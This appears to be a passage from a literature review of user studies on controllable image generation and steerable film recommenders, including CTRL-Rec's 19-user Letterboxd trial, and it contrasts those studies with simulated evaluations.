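In *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025), eight people set the proportions of attributes in a collection of generated pictures. They liked the sliders, but two objected that the system treated the attributes as independent when they wanted to link them. Some users may therefore want attributes linked even after a designer has worked to separate them.

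In other studies, people judge the output but don't use the controls themselves. *CompSlider* (2025) had people compare pictures from two systems at fixed slider settings. They preferred the new system 55 per cent of the time and the older one 34 per cent. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) paid online workers to pick out pictures that matched a concept, as a check on its automatic scores. On faces, one version of its model scored 86 per cent for recognising concepts but only 40 per cent for steering them. Such judgements show whether a change is visible and looks right, but not whether someone could use the controls to get a result they wanted.

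### Real users and steerable recommenders

The most informative recent user study of recommenders involves typed requests instead of latent dimensions. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) lets users type requests to an ordinary film recommender. During training, a language model rates how well films fit invented requests, and two smaller models learn to reproduce its ratings. The system can then score every film against a new request almost instantly and combine the result with the user's usual ranking.

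Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, tried the system with recommendations based on their own ratings. They had eight minutes to find appealing films using genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using the same filters plus typed requests.

| Average | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control, 1 to 7 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences, 1 to 7 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
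| Satisfaction with the films, 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort, 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Films marked "interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Films already seen | 15% | 5% |

People felt more in control and more satisfied, but the differences in effort and in the number of films they marked "interested" could be due to chance. With 19 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

Some of the requests could not be expressed directly on a panel with a slider for each of 20 tag clusters. One participant wanted films like *Dune* or *The Lord of the Rings*, and another wanted something to watch with a partner. A third knew the "vibe" they wanted but said they couldn't assign it to a genre. However, the study compared typing with filters that only include or exclude films, so it doesn't show that typing is better than a slider that works by degrees.

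*Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a longer trial, in which people could switch between ordinary and more varied recommendations over 53 days. Average satisfaction was 3.93 out of 5. People clicked on 65 per cent of the ordinary recommendations and 62 per cent of the varied ones, but they chose the setting themselves, so the difference may reflect who chose each setting and when. A switch between two rankings is also a much simpler control than a set of attributes.

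*Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) found that some people welcomed detailed settings and others thought them unnecessary. It warns that adding options can overload people without making them feel more in control. This is a practical objection to giving each interpretable dimension its own slider, even if every slider works.

### How much of the evidence is simulated

Nearly all the evidence in the preceding sections that latent dimensions can steer a recommender comes from simulation. Researchers altered recorded users' vectors, or had a program make the requests, then scored the new recommendation lists automatically.

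Öncel and colleagues tested adding each genre that a user's written profile didn't mention, one at a time. Most of these additions are probably requests the user would never make. The tests show whether the system responds to an edit, but not whether the response helps the user, since a fan of war films may not want more musicals.

Simulations can cover thousands of users and every attribute, and they can detect side effects that a person looking at ten films would miss. If a dimension has no effect in a simulation, there is little point in testing it with people. A good result in a simulation is harder to interpret, because the simulated user has exactly one goal, describes it in the system's own vocabulary and never gives up.

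Carroll and colleagues ran a simulation and a user study. In the simulation, they took the recommendations of two MovieLens users and had a language model try to turn one list into the other. The model could see the target list, write up to three requests from each starting set of filters, and keep the best result. Its requests removed 30 to 45 per cent of the distance between the lists that remained after using the best filters alone. Real people have no target list, and in the user study, the 19 Letterboxd users marked only slightly more films as interesting with a similar system.

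*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) cites solid evidence from earlier studies that control makes people more satisfied with recommendations, even when accuracy suffers. It objects that these studies assume people know what to adjust, when they may only sense that something is wrong with what they are shown. This was true of the writer who liked the "Dissonance" slider but could not have asked for it. The problem can't arise in a simulation, because the program chooses which control to adjust.
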